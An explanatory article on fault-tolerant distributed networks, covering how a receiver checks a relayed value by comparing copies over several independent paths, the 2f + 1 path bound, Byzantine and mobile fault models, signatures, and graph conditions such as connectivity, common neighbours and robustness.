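# Checking relayed messages through several independent neighbours in networks with adversarial nodes or links

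## The problem of trusting a value that arrives second-hand

In a network of sensors, robots or programs, each agent usually exchanges messages with only a few others and learns everything else through intermediaries. An intermediary can break down, or an attacker can take control of it or its connections, and the value that arrives then differs from the one sent. Researchers in distributed computing have worked on this problem since the early 1980s. One of their oldest remedies is redundancy, in which the receiving agent collects the same value from several intermediaries and compares the copies.

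In a network of five temperature sensors, A to E, sensor E measures 20 degrees. A is out of E's range, but B, C and D can each exchange messages with both, and each passes E's reading on to A. B and C deliver 20, while D delivers 35. Given that at most one of the three readings can have gone wrong on the way, A can infer that E measured 20, because if E had measured 35, both B and C would have delivered a false number. With only B and D, either reading could be the wrong one, so A could not determine what E measured. Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022), in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches*, use almost the same example, in which two intermediaries contradict each other and a third path breaks the tie.

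Much depends on the words "at most one". If two of the three readings could be false, B and C might have delivered the same wrong number, and nothing in the three messages would let A rule that out. (The general rule is 2f + 1 separate paths for f faulty intermediaries.)

The sensors and their connections form a network, or graph. The agents are its nodes, or vertices, and the connections are its links, or edges. This network has six links: E–B, E–C, E–D, B–A, C–A and D–A. Two agents with a link between them are neighbours. A path is a sequence of different agents, each linked to the next, and its length is the number of links it uses. For example, E–B–A is a path of length two, or a two-hop path. On this path, E is the origin of the value, B is the relay and A is the receiver. The version of the value that reaches A over this path is a copy. B is a common neighbour of A and E because it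 has links to both. Each common neighbour of A and E provides exactly one path of length two between them.

Paths between the same two agents are vertex-disjoint if they share no relay. The three paths through B, C and D are vertex-disjoint because each has a single, different relay. Longer paths can share relays. If B and C were also linked, for example, A would receive a fourth copy over the path E–B–C–A. A faulty B could corrupt both this copy and the one it delivers directly, so A should not count the two as separate confirmations.

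### The two-round relay step

Many algorithms relay values in a fixed routine. Lee and Panagou (2026) describe one with two rounds in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In the first, every agent sends its own value to each of its neighbours. In the second, every agent forwards to each neighbour the values it received in the first.

The forwarded values need labels. B has other neighbours besides E, A among them, so B's second message to A contains several numbers, including A's own value on its way back. In an earlier paper from the same year, Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, pair each value with the index number of its owner. A already knows which neighbour handed it the message. After the second round it can therefore sort its copies both by origin and by relay. In the example, if D is the culprit, the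 exchange looks like this:

| Relay | What E sent in round one | What A received in round two |
|---|---|---|
| B | 20 | 20, labelled E |
| C | 20 | 20, labelled E |
| D | 20 | 35, labelled E |

A sees only the right-hand column.

The routine goes back at least to 1982, when *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, described a commanding general who sends an order to several lieutenants. Each lieutenant repeats the order to the others and then follows the majority of what he has received. If one of three lieutenants is a traitor, a loyal lieutenant receives two true copies and at most one false one. Every lieutenant receives one copy directly from the commander, whereas A receives messages from E only through relays.

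Some algorithms combine the two rounds into one. In *Secure Consensus with Distributed Detection via Two-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2021), each agent sends a single message per time step, containing its own current value and its neighbours' values from the previous step. The relayed values therefore arrive one step late.

### What can go wrong on the way

D's 35 could have several causes, and what A can safely conclude depends on which of them the designer has allowed for.

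In the mildest kind of fault, an agent crashes or a message disappears, and A receives two copies instead of the three it expected. In *Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents*, Wang, Ishii and colleagues (2020) call an agent omissive if it sends nothing to any of its neighbours when it should transmit. A missing copy cannot mislead A about the temperature, but it leaves A with fewer copies to compare.

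A malicious agent may send any message, but it sends the same one to all its neighbours. The term "malicious" is technical and can cover an agent with a broken memory chip as well as one under an attacker's control. The restriction comes from the medium, since a radio broadcast reaches everyone in range with the same content, and robots that observe another robot by camera all see it in the same position. The model otherwise assumes the worst case, in which malicious agents know the whole network and the algorithm and can coordinate with one another.

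A Byzantine agent has the same powers and can also send different things to different neighbours, as it could over separate cables. The name comes from the 1982 paper, in which a traitorous commander orders one lieutenant to attack and another to retreat. For relayed values the difference matters a good deal. E is itself a neighbour of D. If D can only broadcast, E receives the false "35, labelled E" along with A, and recognises at once that its reading has changed. A Byzantine D sends 35 to A and 20 back to E, and E notices nothing. (The origin can be faulty too, and may give its relays different numbers to begin with; comparing copies helps less in that case.)

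In a fourth model, all the agents are honest but some links are faulty. Tseng and Vaidya (2014), in *Iterative Approximate Consensus in the presence of Byzantine Link Failures*, assume an adversary that can alter or drop messages on a limited number of links. They count each direction separately because one can fail without the other, for instance when a radio's transmitter breaks but its receiver still works. Lee and Panagou adopt a similar model in both of their papers and acknowledge that it is weaker than the usual Byzantine one. They use it because agents generally cannot learn the exact answer when some participants are Byzantine. If every agent is honest, each agent's own value is always useful, and the only problem is delivering it intact.

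The damage from an attacked link depends on its position. An attack on D–A in the second round corrupts one copy for A and leaves D's other neighbours unaffected. An attack on E–D in the first round does more damage, because D receives 35 and forwards it unchanged to all its neighbours. None of them, including E, can distinguish this from a malicious D.

Faults can also move. In Tseng and Vaidya's model, the adversary may choose a different set of links in every iteration. Fischer and Parter (2025), in *All-to-All Communication with Mobile Edge Adversary*, trace the mobile adversary to work by Ostrovsky and Yung and compare it to a spreading virus. Under such a model, A cannot build a list of unreliable relays, because past errors do not predict where the next ones will occur. Wang and colleagues point out that when faults move between agents, an agent may still hold a corrupted value after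 the attacker has left it, so the number of agents with wrong values can exceed the number under attack. Their algorithms therefore have each agent treat its own stored value with the same suspicion as its neighbours' values.

### How many faults, and where

None of this is manageable without some limit on the number of faults. Designers usually assume a limit and build it into the algorithm, although the agents do not know which of them are faulty.

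The simplest limit is the f-total model, which allows at most f faulty agents in the whole network. The f-local model allows at most f faulty agents among the neighbours of any one normal agent. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2012) use both models in *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* and note that the f-local model does not limit the total number of faulty agents.

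For example, twelve agents could be arranged like the hours on a clock, each linked to the agents on either side, with faulty agents at 12, 3, 6 and 9. The faults are 4-total because four agents are faulty, but 1-local because each normal agent has only one faulty neighbour. A ring of three thousand agents with every third one faulty would also be 1-local. If the fault at 3 in the original ring moves to 2, however, the agent at 1 has two faulty neighbours, so the faults become 2-local although there are still four of them.

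Every f-total set of faults is also f-local, but the clock shows that the reverse does not hold. Pirani and colleagues call the f-total model the predominant one in the literature. The f-local model suits large networks better, where the number of faulty agents is likely to grow with network size. *Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks* (2025) also makes this point. The f-local model is particularly convenient for two-hop paths. Every relay on such a path is a neighbour of the receiver, so at most f of the relays that serve A can be faulty.

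The corresponding limit for attacked links is F, which Lee and Panagou count differently in two papers. Their paper on Q-learning allows up to F attacked links in each of the two rounds, and the links may differ between rounds. With F = 1, an attacker could alter E's reading on the link to B in the first round and C's message to A in the second, making two of A's three copies false. Their later paper allows F attacks over both rounds together, so F = 1 means at most one false copy. Fischer and Parter use the link counterpart of the f-local model, limiting the share of each agent's links that the adversary controls in a round. In a fully connected network, this lets the total number of controlled links grow roughly with the square of the number of agents.

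### What agents have in place of signatures

A digital signature would answer A's question more directly. E would attach to its reading a code that only E can produce and others can check, so A would notice if a relay changed the number. Signatures are a common way to authenticate a sender across several hops, as *Reliable Communication in a Dynamic Network in the Presence of Byzantine Faults* (2014) acknowledges before turning to disjoint paths. They also reduce the number of paths A needs.

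A needs a key to check E's code and some assurance that the key belongs to E, which normally takes a shared system for issuing or registering keys. Robots from different owners may have no such system, and a cheap battery-powered sensor may lack the computing power to sign every reading. Bonomi, Farina and Tixeuil (2025) add in *On the Solvability of Byzantine-tolerant Reliable Communication in Dynamic Networks* that the guarantee depends on the strength of the cryptography and assumes an adversary with limited computing power. *Reliable Communication in Hybrid Authentication and Trust Models* (2024) deals with networks in which only some of the agents can sign.

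Algorithms that compare copies rely on weaker assumptions. Lamport and his co-authors listed three: every message arrives as sent, the receiver knows who sent it, and the receiver can detect that a message is missing. A needs the second because if D could pose as B and C, it could deliver "35, labelled E" three times and win any vote. Researchers call a link authenticated if the agent at the other end cannot disguise its identity. An authenticated link demands much less than a signature because it covers only the last hop. A knows that D sent the number, but has only D's word that it came from E. *Practical Byzantine Reliable Broadcast on Partially Connected Networks* (2021) notes that such links do not require cryptography. A dedicated cable between two machines is the obvious example.

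The third assumption usually takes the form of synchronous rounds. All agents follow a common timetable, and a copy that has not arrived by the end of the round counts as missing. Without the timetable, A could not tell a lost copy from a slow one. Models with attacked links differ by dropping the first assumption. Yuan and Ishii also assume that each agent knows who its neighbours' neighbours are, so that a faulty relay cannot invent an origin.

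### Consensus

Most algorithms that use relayed values do so to reach consensus, a process in which agents repeatedly combine their neighbours' values with their own until all hold the same one. In the simplest version, each agent replaces its value with an average. Yuan and Ishii give the example of an agent that holds 10 and has four neighbours with 8, 4, 9 and 6; its next value is the mean of all five, 7.4. Its neighbours update simultaneously in the same way, and over many steps the differences shrink. Groups of robots can agree on a meeting point in this way, and *A Discrete-time Reputation-based Resilient Consensus Algorithm for Synchronous or Asynchronous Communications* (2021) lists optimisation and the ranking of web pages among the other uses. In the two papers by Lee and Panagou, the values are learning agents' estimates of how good an action is, and averaging lets each agent take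 account of costs or rewards that only the others observe. However, a false value skews the average of any agent that uses it, and that agent then spreads the error by correctly reporting its own value. A single agent that never moves from 35 can gradually pull the whole network towards 35. Resilient consensus therefore requires that the normal agents converge, and usually also that they stay within the range of their initial values.

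Agents in such a process receive their neighbours' values directly, but some methods also need second-hand ones. *Resilient Average Consensus with Adversaries via Distributed Detection and Recovery* (2024) divides existing methods into two types. In the first, each agent discards the most extreme values it receives and averages the rest, which requires no relaying. In the second, agents try to detect which neighbours are misbehaving. To check that 7.4 is the right result, a neighbour has to know the five numbers that went into it, and some of them may belong to agents that it can reach only through a relay. Lee and Panagou instead put the relayed values that pass the comparison straight into the average.

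## How many separate paths are needed

Suppose A receives s copies of E's reading over vertex-disjoint paths, and at most b of them are false. A accepts a number as soon as t copies agree on it, where t is the acceptance threshold. In the worst case all b false copies contain the same wrong number. To be certain of never accepting it, A needs

t > b.

A also has to accept the true number, whatever the faults do. At least s − b copies are true, and these always reach the threshold if

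s − b ≥ t.

The smallest whole number above b is b + 1. With this as the threshold, the number of copies has to satisfy

s ≥ 2b + 1.

For one false copy A therefore needs three paths and two matching copies, as in the example with B, C and D.

Dolev (1981), in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, gives this rule as an algorithm for networks in which the receiver knows the routes beforehand. The origin sends 2f + 1 copies over vertex-disjoint routes. The receiver discards any copy whose recorded route differs from the planned one, and accepts a value if f + 1 of the remaining copies carry it. If no value has f + 1 copies, the receiver records an empty value, which means the origin either sent nothing or sent too many conflicting values.

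With exactly 2b + 1 copies, b + 1 is the only threshold that works, and the rule is a majority vote. With more copies, the designer has some choice. If A has seven copies and b is 1, any threshold from 2 to 6 works. With a threshold of 2, A can decide as soon as two copies match. With a threshold of 6, A has to wait for almost all of them, but it will not accept a false number even if the designer set b too low and five copies are false.

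### Noticing a false copy and finding the true one

A needs fewer paths if it only has to detect that something has gone wrong. At least one of b + 1 copies is true, so if they all agree, A can accept the number. If they differ, as with B and D alone, A can tell that something changed a copy, but not which copy is true. With two paths, a single faulty relay cannot make A accept a false reading, but it can always prevent A from identifying the true one.

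If faults can only drop messages, b + 1 paths are enough for delivery too. Every copy that arrives is true and at least one arrives, so A can accept the first copy it receives (t = 1).

Many networks both lose and corrupt messages. If at most x copies arrive with a wrong number and at most y fail to arrive, A needs a threshold of x + 1. At least s − x − y true copies reach A, so they are certain to meet the threshold only if s ≥ 2x + y + 1. For example, A needs four paths to handle one altered copy and one lost copy, and five if both are altered.

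| Faults, each affecting one path | Paths needed if faults only drop copies | Paths needed to notice a change | Paths needed to recover the true value | Matching copies needed to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Sending identical copies is the simplest error-correcting code, and coding theory gives the same numbers. Desmedt and Wang (2018), in *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission Revisited*, state the limits for a general class of codes. Under these limits, a receiver with n plain copies can detect up to n − 1 errors if it corrects none, or correct up to (n − 1)/2. If it corrects up to c errors, it can still detect up to n − c − 1.

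This makes an even number of paths more useful than it appears from the table. Suppose A has four copies and a threshold of 3. If one copy is false, the other three still give A the reading. If two are false, no value reaches the threshold, so A accepts nothing. The fourth path therefore prevents a second fault from misleading A, although it does not help A correct that fault.

### Why 2f paths are not enough

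The inequalities show only that no threshold works with fewer than 2b + 1 copies. A might conceivably do better with some other rule, for instance by asking the relays further questions. The following argument rules this out. Let B and D be the only relays, with at most one of them faulty, and consider two situations:

- E measures 20. B is honest and delivers 20, while D is faulty and delivers 35.
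- E measures 35. D is honest and delivers 35, while B is faulty and delivers 20.

A receives 20 from B and 35 from D in both cases, so any rule A follows gives the same answer in both and is wrong in at least one. For 2f relays, the same argument works with two groups of f relays in place of B and D.

Asking further questions does not help A. If E has measured 20, D can ignore E and reply to A exactly as an honest relay would if E had measured 35. If E has measured 35, B can likewise reply as if E had measured 20. A receives the same replies in both cases, however long the exchange lasts. This argument assumes a Byzantine relay, which can send A a false number without E detecting it.

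Random choices do not help A either. Desmedt and Wang cite a theorem by Franklin and Wright for an origin and receiver with only 2f separate paths between them, all usable in both directions. If there are q possible messages, no protocol can guarantee an error probability below ½(1 − 1/q). An attacker who picks a message at random has a probability of 1 − 1/q of picking one that differs from the true message, and A can then only guess between the two. The limit is one in four for a yes-or-no message and almost one in two for a thousand possible messages.

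### From one pair of agents to a whole network

Whether all agents can communicate in this way depends on the network's vertex connectivity, the smallest number of agents whose removal disconnects some of the remaining agents from the others. A network is k-connected if this number is at least k. By Menger's theorem, the smallest number of relays that separates two unlinked agents equals the largest number of vertex-disjoint paths between them. Any two unlinked agents in a (2f + 1)-connected network therefore have at least 2f + 1 such paths between them.

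The classic result comes from Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*. Honest agents can reach agreement if and only if the faulty ones number

- less than half the connectivity of the network, and
- less than a third of all agents.

Agreement here means that all honest agents settle on the same value for what an origin sent, and on the true value if the origin is honest.

The limit of one third comes from the possibility of a faulty origin. Dolev's earlier paper illustrates it with three agents, each linked to the other two. One of them receives a value directly from the origin and a different value from the third agent, which claims to be repeating what the origin sent. The receiver cannot tell whether the origin or the third agent is faulty. If the origin is known to be honest, only the connectivity matters. *Multi-hop Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Honest Dealer Made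 Practical* (2019) states that an honest origin can get its message to all honest agents if and only if the network is at least (2f + 1)-connected.

To show that lower connectivity fails, Dolev extends the argument about B and D. If the connectivity is 2f or less, some set of at most 2f agents separates the network into two parts. Dolev divides this set into two groups of at most f. Every message from one part to the other must pass through one of the groups, and either group could consist entirely of faulty agents. In the simplest case, a ring of four agents, each agent can reach the one opposite only through its two neighbours. Dolev points out that knowing the faulty agent is one of those two would not help. *Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement in Incomplete Networks [Technical Report]* (2020) splits the set in the same way to show that the limit also holds for randomised algorithms in networks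 without a common timetable.

The condition is stricter for a whole network than for one pair. A and E have three vertex-disjoint paths between them, so A can learn E's reading despite one fault. But their network is only 2-connected, because removing A and E leaves the other three sensors with no links. B and C have only A and E as common neighbours, and if one of these is faulty, C may be unable to determine what B measured.

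Connectivity also does not limit how long the paths are. For example, eight agents at the corners of a cube, linked along its edges, form a 3-connected network. But two agents at opposite corners of one face share only two neighbours, and the third path between them has four links. They can withstand one fault only if they also use this longer path.

On longer paths, the receiver has to know which relays handled each copy, but a faulty relay could leave its name off the list or invent a route. In Dolev's algorithm, each relay therefore adds the name of the neighbour that handed it the message, not its own. A faulty relay can still falsify the earlier part of the list, but the next honest agent adds the faulty relay's name. Every false copy then has at least one faulty agent on its list, so f faulty agents can produce at most f false copies whose lists share no names.

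By having each copy of a message list the agents that relayed it, Dolev proves the same limits for agents that do not know the layout of the network. Agents pass messages to all their neighbours, and a receiver accepts a value once f + 1 copies whose lists share no names agree on it. A plain majority of all the copies would not be safe, because a faulty relay can send many false versions along overlapping routes and outnumber the true ones. On a path of length two, the list contains only the neighbour that delivered the copy.

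### Counting faults on paths of length two

The number b in the inequalities refers to false copies, while designers usually set a limit on faulty agents or links. On two-hop paths, a faulty relay spoils at most one of A's copies of E's reading, because only one path passes through it. An attacked link also spoils at most one copy, because only the path through B uses the links E–B and B–A. So b is f if at most f relays are faulty, and F if at most F links are attacked over both rounds.

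These are upper limits. An attacker that alters E's message to B in round one and B's message to A in round two has used two attacks and still produced only one false copy. The worst case is an attacker that spreads its faults over as many relays as possible. (If relays fail at random instead, the useful quantity is the probability of too many failures at once.)

Faults also have to be counted separately for each receiver. A faulty B may corrupt one copy of E's reading for each of its neighbours. This can cause a lot of damage across the network, but each neighbour has at most one false copy.

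A direct link between E and A provides one more path, with no relay on it. When only agents can be faulty, a direct copy from an honest E is always correct, so in *Reliable Communication in Hybrid Authentication and Trust Models*, Chotkan and co-authors let an agent accept a message at once if it comes straight from the origin. When links can be attacked, the direct copy may also be false, and A has to compare it with the relayed copies. A direct link and 2F common neighbours then give the required 2F + 1 copies.

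### Faults that move between rounds

The number of paths needed changes if faults can move while a copy is in transit. Dowden (2017), in *Agreement Protocols on an Arbitrary Network in the Presence of a Mobile Adversary*, considers an adversary that controls up to m agents in each round and can choose a new set for the next. The adversary can also rewrite the memory of any agent it controls, and the false values remain after it leaves.

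Suppose E sends 20 to its relays in round one. The adversary controls m of them and replaces the number they have just stored with 35. In round two it moves to m other relays and makes them send 35 to A. The first m relays are honest again, but they also send 35 because that is the number in their memory. Up to 2m copies are therefore false. With b = 2m, the counting rule requires 4m + 1 paths, so one moving fault requires five paths, while one stationary fault requires three.

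Dowden's method requires E to be honest in round one and A in round two, but not the other way round. This explains why Dowden counts a direct link between E and A as two routes, with E sending its value over the link in both rounds. Either message could be corrupted, because the adversary might control A in round one and change its memory, and might control E in round two. But each round's faults can spoil at most m routes in total, so two neighbours need 4m − 1 relays in addition to their own link.

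Dowden also proves that 4m relays are not enough in general, even over many rounds. Suppose all communication between E and A must pass through 4m relays, in four groups of m. If E measured 20, the adversary can control group 1 in odd rounds and group 2 in even rounds. While it controls one group, the other passes on the false number, 35, from the round before. Groups 1 and 2 then deliver 35 in every round, while groups 3 and 4 deliver 20. If E measured 35, the adversary can do the same with groups 3 and 4 to make them deliver 20. A receives the same messages in both cases, so it cannot tell which number E measured.

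When some paths are longer, Dowden has the origin resend its value in every round but the last. For m = 1 and a network of 20 agents with connectivity 6, the method lasts eight rounds and uses six vertex-disjoint paths. The origin sends 42 copies, of which at least 30 arrive in time, and the adversary can spoil at most 14. A majority vote gives the right answer if the origin stays honest for the first seven rounds and the receiver for the last seven.

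Other researchers have found that moving faults do not raise the number of paths needed. *On Proactive Perfectly Secure Message Transmission* proves that (2f + 1)-connectivity is sufficient for reliable and secret transmission, even if the adversary corrupts a different set of f agents in different rounds. Patra, Choudhary and colleagues (2008), in *Efficient Perfectly Reliable and Secure Communication Tolerating Mobile Adversary*, likewise conclude from earlier work that mobility does not affect whether such transmission is possible. The number needed depends on the assumptions about timing and memory. If all copies reach A before the adversary can move, at most f are false and 2f + 1 paths are enough, however often it moves afterwards. Dowden's proof that 4m relays fail relies on the adversary moving when the copies are halfway and leaving false numbers behind.

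### Signatures, trusted relays and return paths

If messages are signed, the number of paths needed falls to f + 1. A discards any copy that does not match its signature, so an altered copy has the same effect as a lost one. A single path without a faulty relay is therefore enough for a signed message, as Vaidya and Tseng (2026) note in *Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs with Message Authentication*. The signature also has to cover the time of the reading, or D could deliver an old reading.

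Vaidya and Tseng compare the conditions for consensus in networks with two-way links. The connectivity must exceed 2f without signatures and f with them, the same as when agents can only crash. Signatures have a smaller effect on the number of agents required. With synchronous rounds, consensus requires more than 3f agents without signatures, more than 2f with them, and more than f if agents can only crash. A signature shows who sent a value, but a faulty agent can still sign different values for different neighbours.

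Relays known to be honest also reduce the number of paths needed. In one of the algorithms by Chotkan and co-authors, the receiver deletes these trusted relays from each copy's route before checking whether the routes overlap. If no relays remain in a route, that copy counts as a direct one, so a single trusted common neighbour is enough. Where only some agents can sign, another of their algorithms lets an agent that can check signatures accept a message once it has f + 1 signatures and separate paths in total.

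Paths in the opposite direction can make up for missing ones as well, which is useful where some links work only one way. Desmedt and Wang show that f + 1 paths from the origin to the receiver can be enough if f further paths lead back, all of them vertex-disjoint. For f = 1, suppose that B and C can carry messages from E to A, while D can only carry them from A to E. The protocol works as follows:

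1. E splits its reading into two numbers that add up to it, one of them random. It sends one through B and the other through C. Each comes with a check value calculated from a secret key, and the key travels by the other path.
2. A tests both numbers against their check values. If both pass, A adds them up to obtain the reading and sends "OK" back through D.
3. If a test fails, the one faulty relay must be B or C, so D is honest. A sends everything it has received back to E through D, together with a new secret key.
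4. E sees which relay altered its message and sends the reading through the other one, with a check value calculated from the new key.

A forged check value has a small chance of being correct, but the designer can make that chance as small as necessary by using larger numbers. The total is still 2f + 1 separate paths, but now only f + 1 of them have to lead from E to A.

### Two paths and repeated broadcasts

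Under some conditions, repetition can replace the third path. Laclau, Renou and Venel (*Robust Communication on Networks*, 2020) study organisations in which a sender can reach a receiver only through intermediaries with their own interests. At most one participant deviates from the protocol at any stage, but it may be a different one each time.

An ordinary majority over three paths does not work. Suppose each path has two intermediaries and the sender's message is 20. An intermediary on the first path changes it to 35 at one stage, and an intermediary on the second path changes it to 50 at the next. The receiver gets 35, 50 and 20. It would get the same numbers if the message had been 35 and intermediaries on the second and third paths had changed it. A majority over five paths would work, which agrees with Dowden's figure for a single moving fault.

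Laclau and colleagues nevertheless need only two paths. Their protocol relies on group broadcasts, in which everyone in a chosen group receives the same message and knows that the others have received it too. With E as the origin, B and C as the only relays and A as the receiver, it takes six stages:

1. In stage 1, E broadcasts its reading to B and C.
2. In each of stages 2 to 6, B and C separately broadcast the reading to both A and E. Each adds a random number as a key and draws a new one every time.
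3. If E hears a relay broadcast a wrong reading, it sends both relays a report in the next stage. The report contains the relay's name, the stage and the key.
4. A relay that receives a report repeats it in every later stage.

A sends nothing and decides at the end. If B and C delivered the same reading in any one stage, A accepts it, because at least one of them was honest in that stage. Otherwise, A looks for a relay that delivered the same reading in three stages. A accepts this reading unless the other relay has delivered, by the last of those three stages, a report containing the key from the first.

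If the two readings never match, exactly one relay was honest in each of the five stages, so one relay was honest at least three times. The reports then protect A against a relay that delivered the same false reading three times.

Suppose E measured 20 and B broadcasts 35 in stages 2, 3 and 4, using the key 7193 in stage 2. E hears this and reports "B, stage 2, 7193" in stage 3. C repeats the report to A in stage 4. C has no link to B and could have learned the key only from E, so A recognises the report as genuine and rejects 35. B cannot discredit C's 20 in the same way because it does not know C's keys and could only guess them. Laclau and colleagues make the chance of guessing correctly zero by drawing keys from all the real numbers between 0 and 1. With ten-digit keys, each guess would have a one in ten billion chance of being right.

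E may even deviate after stage 1. Only one participant can deviate at a time, so both relays are then honest in that stage and A receives two matching readings.

This is consistent with the proof that 2f paths fail, because in that proof D could send A a false number without E hearing it. Here E hears what each relay tells A and can warn A through the other relay. Laclau and colleagues note that two paths would not be enough if agents could only send private messages. They also give another network on which reliable communication is impossible if agents can only broadcast to all their neighbours, so agents must be able to choose which neighbours receive each message.

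The protocol also covers only one deviation per stage, and the number of stages rises quickly with path length. If the two paths contain n agents in total, including the origin and the receiver, the general version takes up to 1 + (n − 3)(2n − 3) stages. That is up to 6 stages for two paths of length two and 28 for two paths of length three.

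## Why paths of length two, and which networks have enough of them

Paths of length two are easy to count, because each common neighbour of two agents provides exactly one and no two of these paths share a relay. Longer paths can share relays, so finding out how many of them are separate may take a lot of computation.

### Counting common neighbours

A network's adjacency matrix is a table with a row and a column for every agent. It contains a 1 where the row's agent and the column's agent have a link, and a 0 elsewhere. If M is this matrix, the entry for agents i and j in its square is

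(M²)ᵢⱼ = Mᵢ₁M₁ⱼ + Mᵢ₂M₂ⱼ + … + MᵢₙMₙⱼ.

Each term stands for one possible relay. It is 1 if that agent has links to both i and j, and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of common neighbours. For the five sensors, M² is:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

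A and E have three common neighbours, enough to correct one false copy, while B, C and D have only two in common. The zeros belong to linked pairs such as A and B, which have no relay in common. (The diagonal gives each agent's own number of neighbours.)

If direct copies may also be false, the direct link has to count as one more path. Lee and Panagou therefore use M² + M, and they show that checking a whole network takes on the order of n³ steps for n agents. This is about 27,000 multiplications for 30 agents and a billion for 1,000, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Designers can therefore repeat the check whenever robots move and their links change. The method also works for one-way links, where the entry for i and j in M² counts the relays that can receive from i and send to j.

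### What changes on longer paths

Without a limit on length, the largest number of paths between two unlinked agents that share no relay equals the smallest number of relays whose removal would disconnect them (Menger's theorem), and standard algorithms find this number quickly. But some of these paths may be very long. Suppose 29 agents form a ring and each is also linked to one agent in the centre. This network is 3-connected, so it has enough paths for one faulty relay. Two agents that are two places apart on the ring have one short path through the centre, another through the agent between them, and a third of 27 links the long way round the ring. *Multi-hop Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Honest Dealer Made Practical* uses a general version of this wheel to show that a receiver in a k-connected network of n agents may have to wait n − k rounds.

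A designer who cannot wait that long can limit the length of the paths, but then Menger's theorem no longer holds in general. The same paper gives an example that Lovász, Neumann-Lara and Plummer published in 1978. It takes the removal of two agents to block all paths of up to five links, although no two of these paths are disjoint. A network of eleven agents with the following four routes from E to A has the same property:

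- E–B–C–D–A
- E–P–Q–C–D–A, which avoids B
- E–B–R–S–D–A, which avoids C
- E–B–C–T–U–A, which avoids D

These are the only routes with at most five links. No single relay is on all of them, so separating E from A requires removing two relays, such as B and C. Yet any two of the routes share B, C or D. There are two disjoint paths, E–B–R–S–D–A and E–P–Q–C–T–U–A, but the second has six links, one more than the limit allows.

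Counting disjoint paths can therefore understate the evidence that A has. If the same number arrives over all four routes and at most one relay is faulty, A can accept it, because no single relay could have changed every copy. The paper's broadcast protocol uses this test. A receiver accepts a message if no set of f agents could together have handled all its copies, even if the receiver cannot find f + 1 disjoint routes. On two-hop paths, this test gives the same result as counting disjoint paths, since blocking all the paths means removing every common neighbour.

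Finding the largest number of disjoint paths also becomes harder as the length limit rises. Huber (2022), in *How quickly can you pack short paths?*, summarises what Itai, Perl and Shiloach proved in 1982:

| Longest path allowed | How to find the most disjoint paths |
|---|---|
| 2 links | Count the common neighbours |
| 3 or 4 links | Solve a matching problem, which takes polynomial time |
| 5 or more links | NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known |

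With a limit of three hops, each common neighbour of E and A provides a two-hop path. A three-hop path needs a neighbour of E and a neighbour of A that are linked to each other. Forming as many of these pairs as possible without using any node twice is a standard matching problem. Huber reports that with a limit of five hops, even finding a good approximation is hard.

The difficulty depends mainly on the number and length of the paths. For a few short paths, an algorithm by Golovach and Thilikos takes time that grows only slightly faster than the number of links. A designer who needs three paths of at most five links may well be able to find them, even in a large network. The problem is also easy if only the combined length of the paths is limited, but then one path may be far too long.

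Longer paths also have more relays that can fail. If each relay has an independent 10 per cent chance of being faulty, a path of two links, which has one relay, fails one time in ten. A path of five links has four relays and fails about one time in three.

The f-local model, which limits faults among each honest agent's neighbours, also gives weaker guarantees on longer paths. On a path of three links, one relay is a neighbour of E and the other is a neighbour of A. If E and A are honest, each has at most f faulty neighbours, so up to 2f of the disjoint paths between them may deliver false copies. On a path of four links, the middle relay need not be a neighbour of either, so the model no longer limits the number of false copies.

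### A condition that is hard to check

Some consensus algorithms discard extreme values and so need no relays. They usually depend on a different condition, called r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-empty groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group.

This prevents two groups of agents from getting stuck on different values. Suppose half the agents hold 20 and the other half hold 35, and each agent discards the highest and lowest values it receives. If every agent has only one neighbour in the other half, it discards that neighbour's value every time, and no agent's value ever changes. Lee and Panagou note that many resilient learning algorithms require (2F + 1)-robustness for this reason.

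Checking r-robustness is coNP-complete. If a network fails the condition, one pair of groups is enough to prove it, and that proof is quick to check. But to show that a network passes, a checker may have to rule out every pair of groups, and no efficient general method is known. For 30 agents there are about 103 trillion such pairs, compared with 435 pairs of agents to check for common neighbours. *Resilient Average Consensus with Adversaries via Distributed Detection and Recovery* makes a similar comparison in favour of its own two-hop condition, which takes fewer than n(n − 1) simple checks.

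Robustness concerns how groups influence each other through direct links, while the common-neighbour condition concerns how one agent checks another's value. Researchers have not yet worked out how the two conditions are related in general.

### How many neighbours guarantee enough relays

If every agent has enough neighbours, any two of them must have some in common. Suppose each of the n agents has at least d neighbours. If E and A have no link, all their neighbours are among the other n − 2 agents. Their two lists of neighbours contain at least 2d names in total, but at most n − 2 different ones. At least

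2d − (n − 2) = 2d − n + 2

agents therefore appear on both lists. If E and A do have a link, each is on the other's list, and at least d − 1 names on each list remain. They then have at least

2(d − 1) − (n − 2) = 2d − n

common neighbours.

In a network of 30 agents with one faulty relay, two unlinked agents need three common neighbours. If every agent has 15 neighbours, two unlinked agents are guaranteed to share only two, so the designer has to require 16. The requirement is also 16 if an attacker can alter one message on a link. In that case, linked agents need two common neighbours as well as their direct link, and they share at least two when every agent has 16 neighbours. Such a network has 240 links, more than half of the 435 in a complete network, where every agent is linked to every other.

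Dowden uses the same argument for faults that move between rounds. If m agents can be faulty in each round, every agent needs more than n/2 + 2m − 1 neighbours, or at least 17 for one moving fault among 30 agents. Dowden also gives a network showing that this requirement cannot be lower in general. A version for one stationary fault has two groups of 14 agents, with links between all members of each group, and two more agents with links to everyone. Every agent has at least 15 neighbours, half the network. But two agents from different groups share only the two connecting agents as neighbours, so one faulty relay can prevent them from learning each other's values.

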